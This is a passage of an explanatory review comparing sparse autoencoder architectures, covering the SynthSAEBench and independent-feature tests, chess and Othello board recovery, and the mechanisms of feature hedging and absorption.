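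The result for p-annealing is harder to predict. Fewer weak false detections could improve its F1, but its training starts with the L1 penalty, which did badly in the standard configuration. Whether its directions would also improve depends on how much that early phase determines them.

The absence of TopK matters more for comparing the two synthetic tests, because TopK was the only architecture that did well when features fired independently. However, Korznikov and colleagues ran TopK on *SynthSAEBench* themselves.

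### Why do the two synthetic tests disagree?

The two tests differ in many ways at once:

| | Independent features | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | 16,384 in 768 dimensions |
| Average overlap with nearest feature | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Active features per sample | 20 | 34 |
| Dependence between features | None | Trees, exclusive siblings, weak correlations |
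| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Training samples | Not stated | 200 million |
| Measure of recovery | Features with a cosine of at least 0.8 | MCC and F1 |

If the data caused the different rankings, Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders should have ranked in a different order when trained on *SynthSAEBench*. In an appendix, the researchers report training their four architectures on it with the same hyperparameters as before and measuring recovery by mean max cosine similarity.

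| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK was best and Matryoshka worst, much as with independent features. This is the most direct evidence available on the disagreement, and it rules out the simplest explanation, that adding trees and correlations to the data is enough to put Matryoshka ahead. It also counts against Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that TopK won the first test only because the data were simple.

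At least part of the cause must therefore be how the two groups built, trained or scored their autoencoders. Several differences could be responsible, and no experiment has separated their effects.

#### Width

Korznikov and colleagues don't give the width of their autoencoders on *SynthSAEBench*, but judging by the scores, it was probably well above the recommended 4,096. One latent can't be close to many features at once. A latent that represents four perpendicular features equally has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, the average recovery can't be much higher than 0.5. TopK reached 0.825, which would take at least about 11,000 latents if the average includes all the planted features, as it did in their first test.

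Width could change how the architectures rank. When latents are scarce, an autoencoder can represent only some features, and Matryoshka training favours common, general ones. This bias may be less useful when there are enough latents for every feature. This is plausible but untested, since neither group reports results for the same architectures at several widths.

Width also affects which features the scores count. At the recommended width, MCC leaves out most of the planted features, while Korznikov and colleagues' measure includes all of them. In their first test with long-tailed firing rates, BatchTopK recovered 297 of 3,200 features, or 9%. If those 297 were all among the most frequent quarter of features, and the score had counted only that quarter, BatchTopK would have scored 37%. The failures would look less severe, but TopK would still have been far ahead.

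#### Tuning and training length

Some of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders appear to have been poorly trained. With k = 20 on *SynthSAEBench*, TopK had an explained variance of 0.897 and BatchTopK only 0.799. BatchTopK should be able to reconstruct at least about as well as TopK, so the gap of 0.10 suggests that its training missed a better solution. The rough estimate for independent features also suggested poor training, but this comparison uses a measured score from TopK instead of an estimate.

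JumpReLU and BatchTopK also performed nearly identically in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, but their recovery differed by 0.12 at k = 20 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments. If the two architectures are about equally good when well tuned, that difference is more likely to come from the settings than from the architectures.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned their autoencoders for the benchmark, adjusting JumpReLU's starting threshold and the starting length of its decoder directions as well as its bandwidth. They showed that giving each Matryoshka group its own auxiliary loss improved recovery over the standard loss, especially at low L0. This experiment confirms that tuning affects Matryoshka's score on these data, but it doesn't show that tuning could move Matryoshka from last place to first.

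Training length is another possible explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each autoencoder for about 195,000 steps. Without the corresponding figure for Korznikov and colleagues, we can't tell from the papers whether their slower architectures just needed more training.

#### Overlap and hierarchy

The data may still contribute to the disagreement, because features overlap more than twice as much in the first test as in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with fewer dimensions reached an overlap of 0.26, well short of the first test's 0.36. It shows that overlap affects reconstruction and recovery differently for matching pursuit, but it didn't include TopK, so it doesn't show that overlap puts TopK ahead of the others.

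The trees are the most natural explanation for Matryoshka's success in the standard benchmark. Bussmann argues that the method works because the first latents have to reconstruct well by themselves. A later latent for "dog" then can't represent "animal" in place of the earlier latent for it. Independent features have no parents to protect, so the nested loss helps little and may even do harm. When all 3,200 features are equally common, the first small group of latents can represent only a few of them individually, and it might reduce the error more by learning blends of features.

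This account is only a hypothesis until someone trains a Matryoshka autoencoder on a version of *SynthSAEBench* without trees. Korznikov and colleagues show that trees aren't enough for Matryoshka to win, but if its training went wrong in their experiments, trees could still explain its advantage when training goes well.

#### When reconstruction and recovery agree

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as further evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct well while recovering features poorly. That is fair within each architecture, since an explained variance of 0.80 came with a recovery of only 0.32. Across architectures, however, the two measures give nearly the same ranking in their results on *SynthSAEBench*. The order is identical at k = 20, and at k = 100 only JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are almost tied, swap places. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found nearly the opposite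 on the same planted features.

The two results are compatible if they reflect different kinds of variation. A badly trained autoencoder tends to have both poor reconstruction and poor directions, so when training quality varies a lot, reconstruction and recovery improve or worsen together. Once every autoencoder is well trained, the remaining differences in reconstruction may come mostly from how much each one gains by blending features or exploiting overlap. In that case, better reconstruction goes with worse recovery.

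TopK's result at k = 20 suggests that both effects can occur in the same autoencoder. Each sample has 34 active features, so if each latent represented a single feature, TopK could represent only 20 of them and would leave roughly a third of the variance unexplained. It left only a tenth unexplained, probably because some of its latents combine features, such as a parent and its child. That would also help explain why its recovery was 0.64 and not closer to 1.

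Adding TopK to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, with their training settings and with both 4,096 and 16,384 latents, would resolve much of this. If TopK outperformed Matryoshka at both widths, its success in the other experiments would look like a real advantage of the architecture. If it did so only at the larger width, the number of latents would be the main cause. If it did worse at both, the most likely explanation would be that Korznikov and colleagues' settings happened to suit TopK better than the other architectures.

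## Which architectures recover the board in chess and Othello models?

Gated and p-annealed autoencoders recover more of the board from chess and Othello models than ReLU autoencoders with a plain L1 penalty. It's unclear which of the two is better. Researchers have hardly tested the designs that did best on planted data on board-game models. Even the best autoencoders lack an accurate latent for many facts about the board, although their latents together reveal most of the position.

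### Why the board counts as ground truth

Karvonen and colleagues used Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess model, which have the same architecture, with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Both models receive only lists of moves, so any information in their activations about the board position must come from the moves.

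Karvonen's post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* gives several reasons to think that the models track the board. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time and the Othello model 99.99%. There are about 10⁵⁸ possible Othello games, so the model can't have memorized them. Karvonen also cites linear probes and interventions like those described earlier.

The Othello model sometimes makes illegal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sampled 1,000 games from it, and 885 contained no illegal move, which implies that about 99.8% of moves were legal. The model may also not track the board in one unified way. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) cites studies that found it relies mostly on local rules of thumb. The model is still suitable for testing autoencoders, because the test only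 requires the activations to contain the facts about the board, and the probes show that they do.

The chess model, like Othello-GPT, represents the board from the point of view of the player to move. One of its latents fired for a knight on e2 in some positions and on e7 in others. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. That square is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is.

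The scoring has to exclude facts about the board that can be guessed from a token's position in the text. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so Karvonen and colleagues don't count pieces on those squares. Counting them raised the board reconstruction score of an autoencoder on the chess model's first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer contains very little information about the board.

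Chess is the more realistic test. Each chess token is a single character, so the model has to combine several tokens to process one move, while each Othello token is a complete move. The chess games also come from human players, so some arrangements of pieces are far more common than others.

### The best scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activations from the sixth layer, where linear probes are accurate. They used four types: ReLU with L1, gated, and a p-annealed version of each. The autoencoders had widths of 4,096 and 8,192, which are 8 and 16 times the number of activation dimensions. They trained each one on 300 million tokens and varied the initial weight of the sparsity penalty from 0.02 to 2.0 to get a range of L0 values.

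The table compares the best autoencoders with the two reference points described earlier. The last column shows the best autoencoder's gain over the random-weights score as a share of the probe's gain over that score.

| Score | Random weights | Best autoencoder | Linear probes | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 43% |
| Chess board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 87% |
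| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 35% |
| Othello board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 96% |

Each figure is the best that any autoencoder reached, so the coverage and reconstruction scores for a game may come from different autoencoders.

The Othello coverage score may be too low because of how the code calculates it. Cao and colleagues reused the scoring code and found that it divides the total by 192 properties, which include empty squares, but gives no credit for empty squares. Only 128 properties can contribute, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.667. They left their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the original study, which implies that the published 0.52 has the same problem.

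If so, the corrected coverage would be 0.78 for the best autoencoder and 0.41 for the random network, and the best autoencoder would close 64% of the gap. The correction is more plausible because it gives the random network about the score that a detector that is always on would get. The probes' score of 0.99 is above the supposed maximum, so Karvonen and colleagues must have calculated that score differently. The error wouldn't affect comparisons between architectures, because it lowers all their scores by the same proportion.

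After submitting the paper, Karvonen also applied both scores to the models' own neurons, using activations inside the sixth layer's multilayer perceptron, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The neurons scored surprisingly well, especially on Othello coverage, although the autoencoders reconstructed the board better. A high Othello coverage score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the autoencoder separated features that were mixed together in the model.

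### Latents for arrangements of pieces

Karvonen's post describes latent 172, a chess latent that seems to represent an arrangement of several pieces. White had a knight on f3 98% of the time when the latent fired, and 100% of the time when it fired at more than 20% of its maximum strength.

The same latent also carried information about a black bishop on g4. The bishop was there 79% of the time when the latent fired at all, and 98% of the time when it fired at more than half its maximum strength. The bishop attacks the knight from g4, a common arrangement early in a game. A reader of the post suggested the latent might represent an opening.

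At a threshold of zero, the latent counts toward board reconstruction for the knight but not for the bishop, because its 79% precision for the bishop is too low. At a threshold of half the maximum, it counts for both but fires less often. The score uses one threshold for the whole autoencoder, and the best one was usually between 0 and 20% of the maximum, so the score misses some of the information the latents carry about the board.

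Karvonen looked for precise latents partly because of research on chess players. Experts remember realistic positions very well but not random ones, which suggests they remember meaningful patterns instead of individual squares. A language model might do the same.

### Which chess concepts do the latents detect?

Karvonen and colleagues also scored strategic properties of chess positions, and the table gives the results for most of them. The reconstruction column shows the results of applying the board reconstruction method to each property.

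| Property | Linear probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| *En passant* capture is available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player can still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Squares threatened by the opponent | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
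| Two similar pieces can reach one square | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A high score is meaningful only if the random network scores much lower. The score for having a queen was 0.96, but the random network scored 0.93, so this result is weak evidence that the autoencoder found anything the model had learned. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some properties correlate with the move number or with patterns in the text, such as "0-0" for castling. The result for *en passant*, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent moves a pawn two squares, is much stronger evidence. The capture is rare and depends on the position, and coverage was 0.90, compared with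 0.06 for the random network.

The perfect score for check calls for more caution because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so a latent could detect the sign without detecting the attack on the king. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* tested this by giving the model games in which White was in check but the plus sign was missing. Almost none of the latents that normally predict check fired, and the model had nearly a 40% chance of ignoring the check and predicting an illegal move.

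Increasing the latents' activations made the model much more likely to predict a king move, so they still affect its predictions. The post also describes one latent for checks from the side by a rook or queen and another for checks by a knight. But without the plus sign, the model often fails to treat the king as being in check, so the autoencoder may have accurately recovered the model's concept of check, even though that concept differs from the one in the rules.

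A low score is also hard to interpret if the linear probe does badly, because the model may not represent the property in a form the autoencoder could find. The best latent for a fork, which is an attack on two or more pieces at once, had an F1 of 0.38, but the probe reached only 0.68 even though it had labels to learn from. Six of the properties had probe scores below 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't represent them linearly, and add that it may not represent them at all.

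The ability to give check is a clearer example of a feature the autoencoders missed. The probe scored 0.93, so almost all of the information is linearly accessible, but the best latent scored only 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the random network. A detector that was always on would also score 0.52 if the property held in 35% of positions. Reconstruction scored even lower, at 0.27, because few latents detected the property with the required precision.

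The same results include a row for the contents of individual squares, with a coverage of 0.41 and a reconstruction score of 0.67. These are well below the headline scores of 0.48 and 0.85, although both pairs are supposed to be the best scores for the sixth layer. Karvonen and colleagues don't explain the difference. A change in the scoring method seems unlikely, because the probes and the random network have the same scores in both places. The lower figures may come from a smaller or earlier set of autoencoders. If so, the best autoencoders in the full set might also score higher on some of the strategic properties than these results show.

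### Does the frontier identify the best autoencoders?

Karvonen and colleagues plotted loss recovered against L0 and coloured each autoencoder by its coverage or board reconstruction. Both scores were highest around the elbow of the frontier, where an autoencoder recovers most of the loss with few active latents. These autoencoders also seemed the most coherent when the researchers inspected their latents by hand.

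This supports using the frontier to choose L0. It less strongly supports using the frontier to choose an architecture, because all the architectures have an elbow, and a higher frontier at the elbow doesn't necessarily mean better coverage.

**Width.** Autoencoders with 8,192 latents had better coverage and board reconstruction than those with 4,096, although the two widths did equally well on L0 and loss recovered. In the plots of recovery against L0, the two widths of ReLU autoencoder appear as parallel lines. Karvonen and colleagues had expected the extra capacity to help, and they see this as evidence that their scores can detect improvements that the usual ones miss.

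Some of the improvement in coverage could be due to chance. Coverage uses the best latent for each property, and the best of 8,192 latents will tend to score higher than the best of 4,096 even if the additional latents are no better than the rest. Training autoencoders of both widths on the random network would show how large this effect is. The improvement in board reconstruction is better evidence that wider autoencoders recover more of the board, because the researchers tested the selected latents on separate games, which makes chance less likely to inflate the score.

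**Architecture.** ReLU with L1 was behind the other designs on the usual scores and on coverage, so in this case the frontier pointed in the right direction. Comparing gated with p-annealed autoencoders is harder, because Karvonen and colleagues describe the results in two ways that don't quite agree:

- In one passage, p-annealed ReLU autoencoders have about the same coverage as gated ones, but the gated ones recover more of the loss.
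- In another, p-annealed and gated autoencoders are about equal on the usual scores, but p-annealing is clearly better on coverage and board reconstruction.

The second passage may include gated autoencoders trained with p-annealing, which would make the two passages easier to reconcile. Karvonen's post doesn't settle this, because he writes that autoencoders trained with p-annealing typically did best on the new scores, and that could also cover both gated and ungated ones. The paper shows each training method's results as points in scatter plots, without a table of averages or any measure of variation between repeated runs, so it's hard to say how large the differences are.

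In both versions, p-annealing does better on recovery than its position on the frontier would suggest. Choosing between the two designs by loss recovered would favor gated autoencoders or show no difference, but the gated ones have no advantage in coverage. Reconstruction was a similarly poor guide to choosing among the better designs on *SynthSAEBench*.

Settings that work well in one layer can also fail in another. Karvonen took the architecture and settings of an autoencoder that did well on the sixth layer and used them on every other layer. On the chess model's third layer, fewer than 100 latents survived, and the autoencoder did very badly on both scores. An architecture could therefore look poor in a comparison just because the researchers tuned it on different activations.

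### An earlier test that found few board features

A few months before the board-game study, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Research Report*, reported a much more discouraging result with Othello. They trained their own Othello model and a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and 1,024 latents, then looked for latents that indicated whether a given square was empty, held the player's own disc or held an opponent's disc.

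Each latent's score was its AUROC, the probability that it has a higher value on a random position where a property holds than on a random one where it doesn't. Chance is 0.5, and the passing threshold was 0.9. Linear probes reached this threshold for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and contents, while the autoencoder reached it for nine.

All nine latents detected whether a square was empty. This is the easiest kind of fact to detect, because a square never becomes empty again after someone plays there, whereas a disc can change colour many times. The best latent for disc colour had an AUROC of 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs never change colour.

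Several aspects of the experiment made success harder. The Othello model had trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million and made illegal predictions 5% of the time. The autoencoder had seen about 21 million activations, counting repeats, compared with 300 million in the later study. Its encoder and decoder also had to use the same directions. When the researchers removed that restriction and tried earlier layers, the number of features rose from nine to 33.

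Another group reported in the comments that it got very similar results with a better Othello model, Li and colleagues' original. It trained autoencoders with various widths and penalties on the model's sixth layer.

The requirement that a single latent reach an AUROC of 0.9 explains part of the gap between 33 of 180 features and a board reconstruction score of 0.95. Suppose a latent fires on half of the boards where an opponent's disc is on a given square, and never otherwise. Its AUROC is only 0.75, because on the other half its value is zero, just as it is when the disc is absent. To reach 0.9 without false detections, it would have to fire on at least 80% of the boards with the disc. The test therefore misses properties that the autoencoder divides among several latents.

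One commenter predicted this kind of division because the L1 penalty favours one active latent over two. The commenter also expected that the board could be read well from combinations of latents, and Karvonen and colleagues' high board reconstruction scores fit that prediction.

The choice of layer may matter too. Huben and colleagues found up to 30 accurate detectors in the third layer of their model. A commenter who worked with the original model found simple features for single squares mostly in the middle layers, and combinations of nearby squares in later ones. The later layers have to determine which moves are legal, and the contents of each square matter there only as far as they affect legality. Coverage in the sixth layer could be low because the model is already combining the facts on the list.

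### What is known about TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU?

The original study left out all three designs. Karvonen later added TopK to the plots in his post but doesn't discuss how it ranked. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with linear probes on Othello-GPT, and concludes that the autoencoders give a more robust and better separated view of features built from other features. It doesn't rank autoencoder architectures.

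Cao and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, scoring eight architectures on Othello-GPT with the same kinds of measures as Karvonen and colleagues. They tested the original four plus TopK, BatchTopK, and two versions of SpaDE, which activates latents according to how close an activation is to a set of learned points. All the autoencoders had 8,192 latents. They didn't test JumpReLU or Matryoshka.

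With each design's default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, far too wide for a fair comparison. Cao and colleagues therefore matched the architectures as follows:

1. For each architecture, find the autoencoder with the best average of coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and explained variance.
2. Average the L0 values of these eight autoencoders, which gives about 219.
3. For each architecture, select the autoencoder whose L0 is closest to this average, whatever its scores.

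The selected autoencoders had the same width and similar sparsity, with L0 values between 184 and 260, but their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Cao and colleagues show the scores for each architecture only in plots, so the numbers they report don't establish a ranking.

Architecture may not explain the whole range. Karvonen and colleagues trained five of the eight autoencoders on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three, BatchTopK and the two SpaDE versions, on rescaled activations. Cao and colleagues also selected only one autoencoder per architecture, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

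Matching L0 could also put some architectures at a disadvantage. An Othello board has 64 squares, so an L0 of 219 allows more than three active latents per square. An architecture that does best with 60 active latents would be tested far from its best setting. On *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka's advantage over BatchTopK depended heavily on the L0 used for the comparison.

Cao and colleagues do identify a best architecture for a different task, detecting illegal moves without labels. They measured how much the latents changed from one turn to the next, because an illegal move tends to produce a smaller change than a legal one. This method had an AUROC of about 0.68 with the model's raw activations and about 0.75 with the gated autoencoder, the best of the eight. The method uses only the total change in the latents and doesn't require any of them to match a property of the board, so this result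 is little evidence that gated autoencoders recover features better.

The main evidence on JumpReLU comes from Zhang, who trained autoencoders on a model that plays Othello on a smaller, six-by-six board. The autoencoders barely affected the model's ability to predict legal moves. Zhang then tried to explain each latent with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the game, built from about 700 facts. In the first layer, 36% of the latents had an explanation with an F1 above 0.99. One of them fired until someone played on a particular square. By the sixth and last layer, the share had fallen to 7%.

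These figures can't be compared with coverage. Zhang looked for a rule that explained each latent, while coverage is measured by looking for a latent that detects each board property. An autoencoder could have simple explanations for all its latents and still miss most of the board. Zhang also used samples with equal numbers of positions where a latent was active and inactive, which makes false positives seem less common than they are. A rule that is right for 90% of the positions of each kind has an F1 of 0.90 on such a sample, but its F1 in ordinary play would be only 0.47 if the latent is active in 5% of positions.

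Zhang chose JumpReLU after finding in early experiments that TopK made latents much harder to interpret. Zhang attributes this to TopK's fixed number of active latents, since a simple position near the start of a game gets as many as a complicated one in the middle. The thesis includes no scores for the TopK autoencoders, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the difference was.

The explanation is plausible for Othello because every move adds a disc. If the model has features only for discs, the number of latents that should be active changes during the game, which would favour JumpReLU and BatchTopK over TopK. But if it also has a feature for each empty square, there are always 64 facts to represent, and a fixed limit would be less of a problem. However, on planted data with independent features, TopK recovered the most features even though the number of active ones varied between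 samples.

No published study seems to have compared JumpReLU or Matryoshka with the other designs on coverage and board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues have released their code, models and autoencoders, so the comparison would mostly require training JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. Chess would be more informative than Othello for testing Matryoshka because it has both general facts, such as having a queen, and specific ones, such as having a queen on a particular square. Matryoshka's nested groups of latents might separate these better than other designs do.

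## How can reconstruction improve while the features get worse?

Blending features that tend to fire together reduces an autoencoder's reconstruction error if it has too few latents for all the features, or if L0 is lower than the number of active features. Even when there are enough latents and L0 is high enough, blending can reduce the number of active latents.

A small example with two features, A and B, shows how this works. The features are perpendicular, have length 1, and have strength 1 whenever they fire. B fires half the time that A does and never without A, as "dog" might with "animal".

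### Too few latents

Suppose the autoencoder has a single latent. If the latent points along A, it reconstructs the activation perfectly when A fires alone. When A and B both fire, it misses B, so the squared error is 1. Because B fires in half the cases where A fires, the average squared error is 0.50 per firing of A.

Tilting the latent towards B by an angle t makes it slightly wrong when A fires alone but less wrong when both fire. If the latent's value is the activation's projection onto its direction, the squared errors in the two cases are sin²t and 1 − sin 2t. With q for the share of A's firings that include B,

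average error = (1 − q) sin²t + q(1 − sin 2t)

The error is smallest when the tilt t satisfies tan 2t = 2q/(1 − q). For q = 0.5, the best tilt is 31.7°, which reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.19 but also reduces the latent's cosine with A from 1 to 0.85.

| Share of A's firings that include B | Error of the pure latent | Best tilt | Error of the best latent | Cosine of the best latent with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
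| 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.0° | 0.047 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 13.3° | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 31.7° | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 41.4° | 0.09 | 0.75 |

The blend is negligible when B is rare and severe when B nearly always accompanies A. A benchmark that counts cosines above 0.8 would accept the latent in every row except the last.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and reproduced it by training a one-latent ReLU autoencoder on two features in 50 dimensions. B fired in 20% of the samples where A fired. The latent's component along B was about a quarter of its component along A, close to the 0.24 the formula gives.

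Hedging doesn't require one feature to imply the other. In further tests, B could also fire without A:

- When the two features fired independently, the latent learned A correctly. The decoder's constant vector, b_dec, picked up B at a strength of 0.2, which was B's firing rate.
- When B fired more often with A (20%) than without it (10%), the latent tilted towards B if the L1 penalty was weak. A penalty 100 times stronger prevented this, because a tilted latent also fires when B fires alone, which costs more.
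- When B fired less often with A (10%) than without it (20%), the latent acquired a negative component of B. A stronger penalty didn't help, because a negative component causes no extra firings.

A second latent fixed both of the correlated cases, even with the weak penalty, which confirms that the shortage of latents was the cause.

Researchers can't count the features in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the part of their direction that the new ones cover. On Gemma 2 2B, the old directions changed along the new ones more than chance would explain. The effect was much larger for autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The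 old latent that changed most along the new direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use mainly for such links.

Hedging also explains the ceiling on MCC in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't consider this blending of features a flaw in the test, because they want architectures that recover features cleanly even when there are too few latents.

### Enough latents, but fewer active ones with a blend

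If the autoencoder has a second latent, it can reconstruct every activation exactly with one latent along A and the other along B. It then uses one latent when A fires alone and two when both fire, or 1.5 on average. A dictionary with one latent along A and the other along A + B also reconstructs every activation exactly, but never uses more than one latent at a time.

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this second solution. The first latent's encoder subtracts the activation's component along B from its component along A, which gives 1 when A fires alone and 0 when both fire. The second latent's encoder multiplies the component along B by √2. When both features fire, the second latent is √2, and multiplying it by its direction, (A + B)/√2, gives A + B.

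The table compares the two dictionaries, with averages per firing of A.

| Latent directions | L0 needed for exact reconstruction | L1 norm | Squared error if only one latent may fire | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A and A + B | 1 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.85 |

The wrong dictionary does better on both measures of sparsity. At an L0 of 1, it reconstructs the activations perfectly, while the correct dictionary loses a third of their squared length. The wrong dictionary would therefore rank higher on a frontier plot.

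Detection suffers more than the MCC reflects. The latent that points exactly along A stays off whenever B fires, so its recall for A is only 0.5. A is present every time this latent fires, so someone inspecting its firings might never notice the cases it misses.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this feature absorption. They trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, it recovered all four. When the second feature could fire only with the first, it learned the wrong solution described above for the first two features but still recovered the other two.

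The same pattern appears in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent eliminated most of its effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

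Adding latents reduces hedging but increases absorption, because it provides more specific latents that can absorb general features. In the example, adding the second latent removed the tilt but created the gap in A's recall.

A sparsity penalty can also have the reverse effect and erase the specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it isn't what the earlier study described. In their model, each specific direction is a shared direction of length 1 plus its own perpendicular part of length α, and k of them are active. Representing them separately takes k latents and leaves no error. Representing only the shared direction takes one latent and leaves an error of α²k. If each active latent costs λ, the shared direction alone is cheaper when

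λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For α² = 0.5 and k = 3, the threshold is 0.75. Trained TopK autoencoders switched within one budget step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, they kept a general latent alongside latents for the specific parts. Small trained autoencoders therefore seem to behave roughly as the calculation predicts.

### An L0 below the number of active features

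Setting L0 too low has much the same effect as having too few latents. Suppose B can also fire alone, so it needs its own latent, but only one latent may fire on each input. The autoencoder then has to leave one feature out when both fire. If the latent for B stays fixed and the latent for A tilts towards B, the average error when A fires has the same formula as before. The best tilt is again 31.7° for q = 0.5, although there are now enough latents for both features.

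At t = 0, the slope of that expression is −2q, so even a tiny tilt away from the correct dictionary reduces the error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error, so training would move away from it even if it started there.

They confirmed this with five perpendicular features, of which two fire on average, with the first positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. When the correlations were negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative component of "Harry Potter".

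The proof requires only that the two features sometimes fire together. But in the experiment, an L0 of 1.8 caused no mixing when the features were uncorrelated, so a small shortfall in L0 seems to cause mixing mainly when features are correlated. In the correlated cases, the latents barely resembled the features when L0 was below 1.7.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also 11, it recovered the features. At 18, some latents blended features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was affected, and those for the most common features were especially bad.

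Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder with the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88. The trained autoencoder had learned incorrect directions, but at the same L0 its error was 2.73, or 44% lower.

The starting value of L0 mattered too. An autoencoder trained with an L0 that started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 still found the correct features, but when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end of training. Both runs ended with the same L0, so L0 alone doesn't show whether an autoencoder has learned the correct features.

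### What this means for comparing architectures over a range of L0

These results make the frontier a less reliable way to compare architectures below the true L0. In that range, an architecture can improve its reconstruction by mixing features, and one that keeps them separate will look worse. A comparison that averages over many values of L0, or that rewards good reconstruction at very low L0, may therefore favor architectures that mix features.

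Many published comparisons may have used an L0 that is too low. The BatchTopK study compared architectures on Gemma 2 2B at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, and *SAEBench* recommends values from 20 to 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that public autoencoders often have an L0 below 100. They estimate that the right L0 is around 200 for BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Below that, the decoder directions began to overlap much more, as they did in the toy models when L0 was too low.

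The estimate of 200 is uncertain. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's latents for first letters were cleanest with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best value varied by letter, so different latents in one autoencoder may need different values. The two studies also used different autoencoders and tests, and the right L0 may depend on both.

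The right L0 also depends on the autoencoder's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, they got the cleanest latents at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Hedging still caused some blending at that L0. Comparing a narrow and a wide autoencoder at the same L0 therefore means that at least one of them has the wrong L0.

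### Which architectures are affected, and what helps?

Hedging comes from the squared error, which all the architectures minimize in some form. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages blends of positively correlated features, as it did in their toy model. The ReLU design, the oldest of them, may have an advantage here, but it scores poorly on *SynthSAEBench*, probably because other weaknesses outweigh that advantage.

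Absorption comes from pressure for sparsity, and some designs may reward it more than L1 does. In the example, the blend replaces two latents of value 1 with one of value √2:

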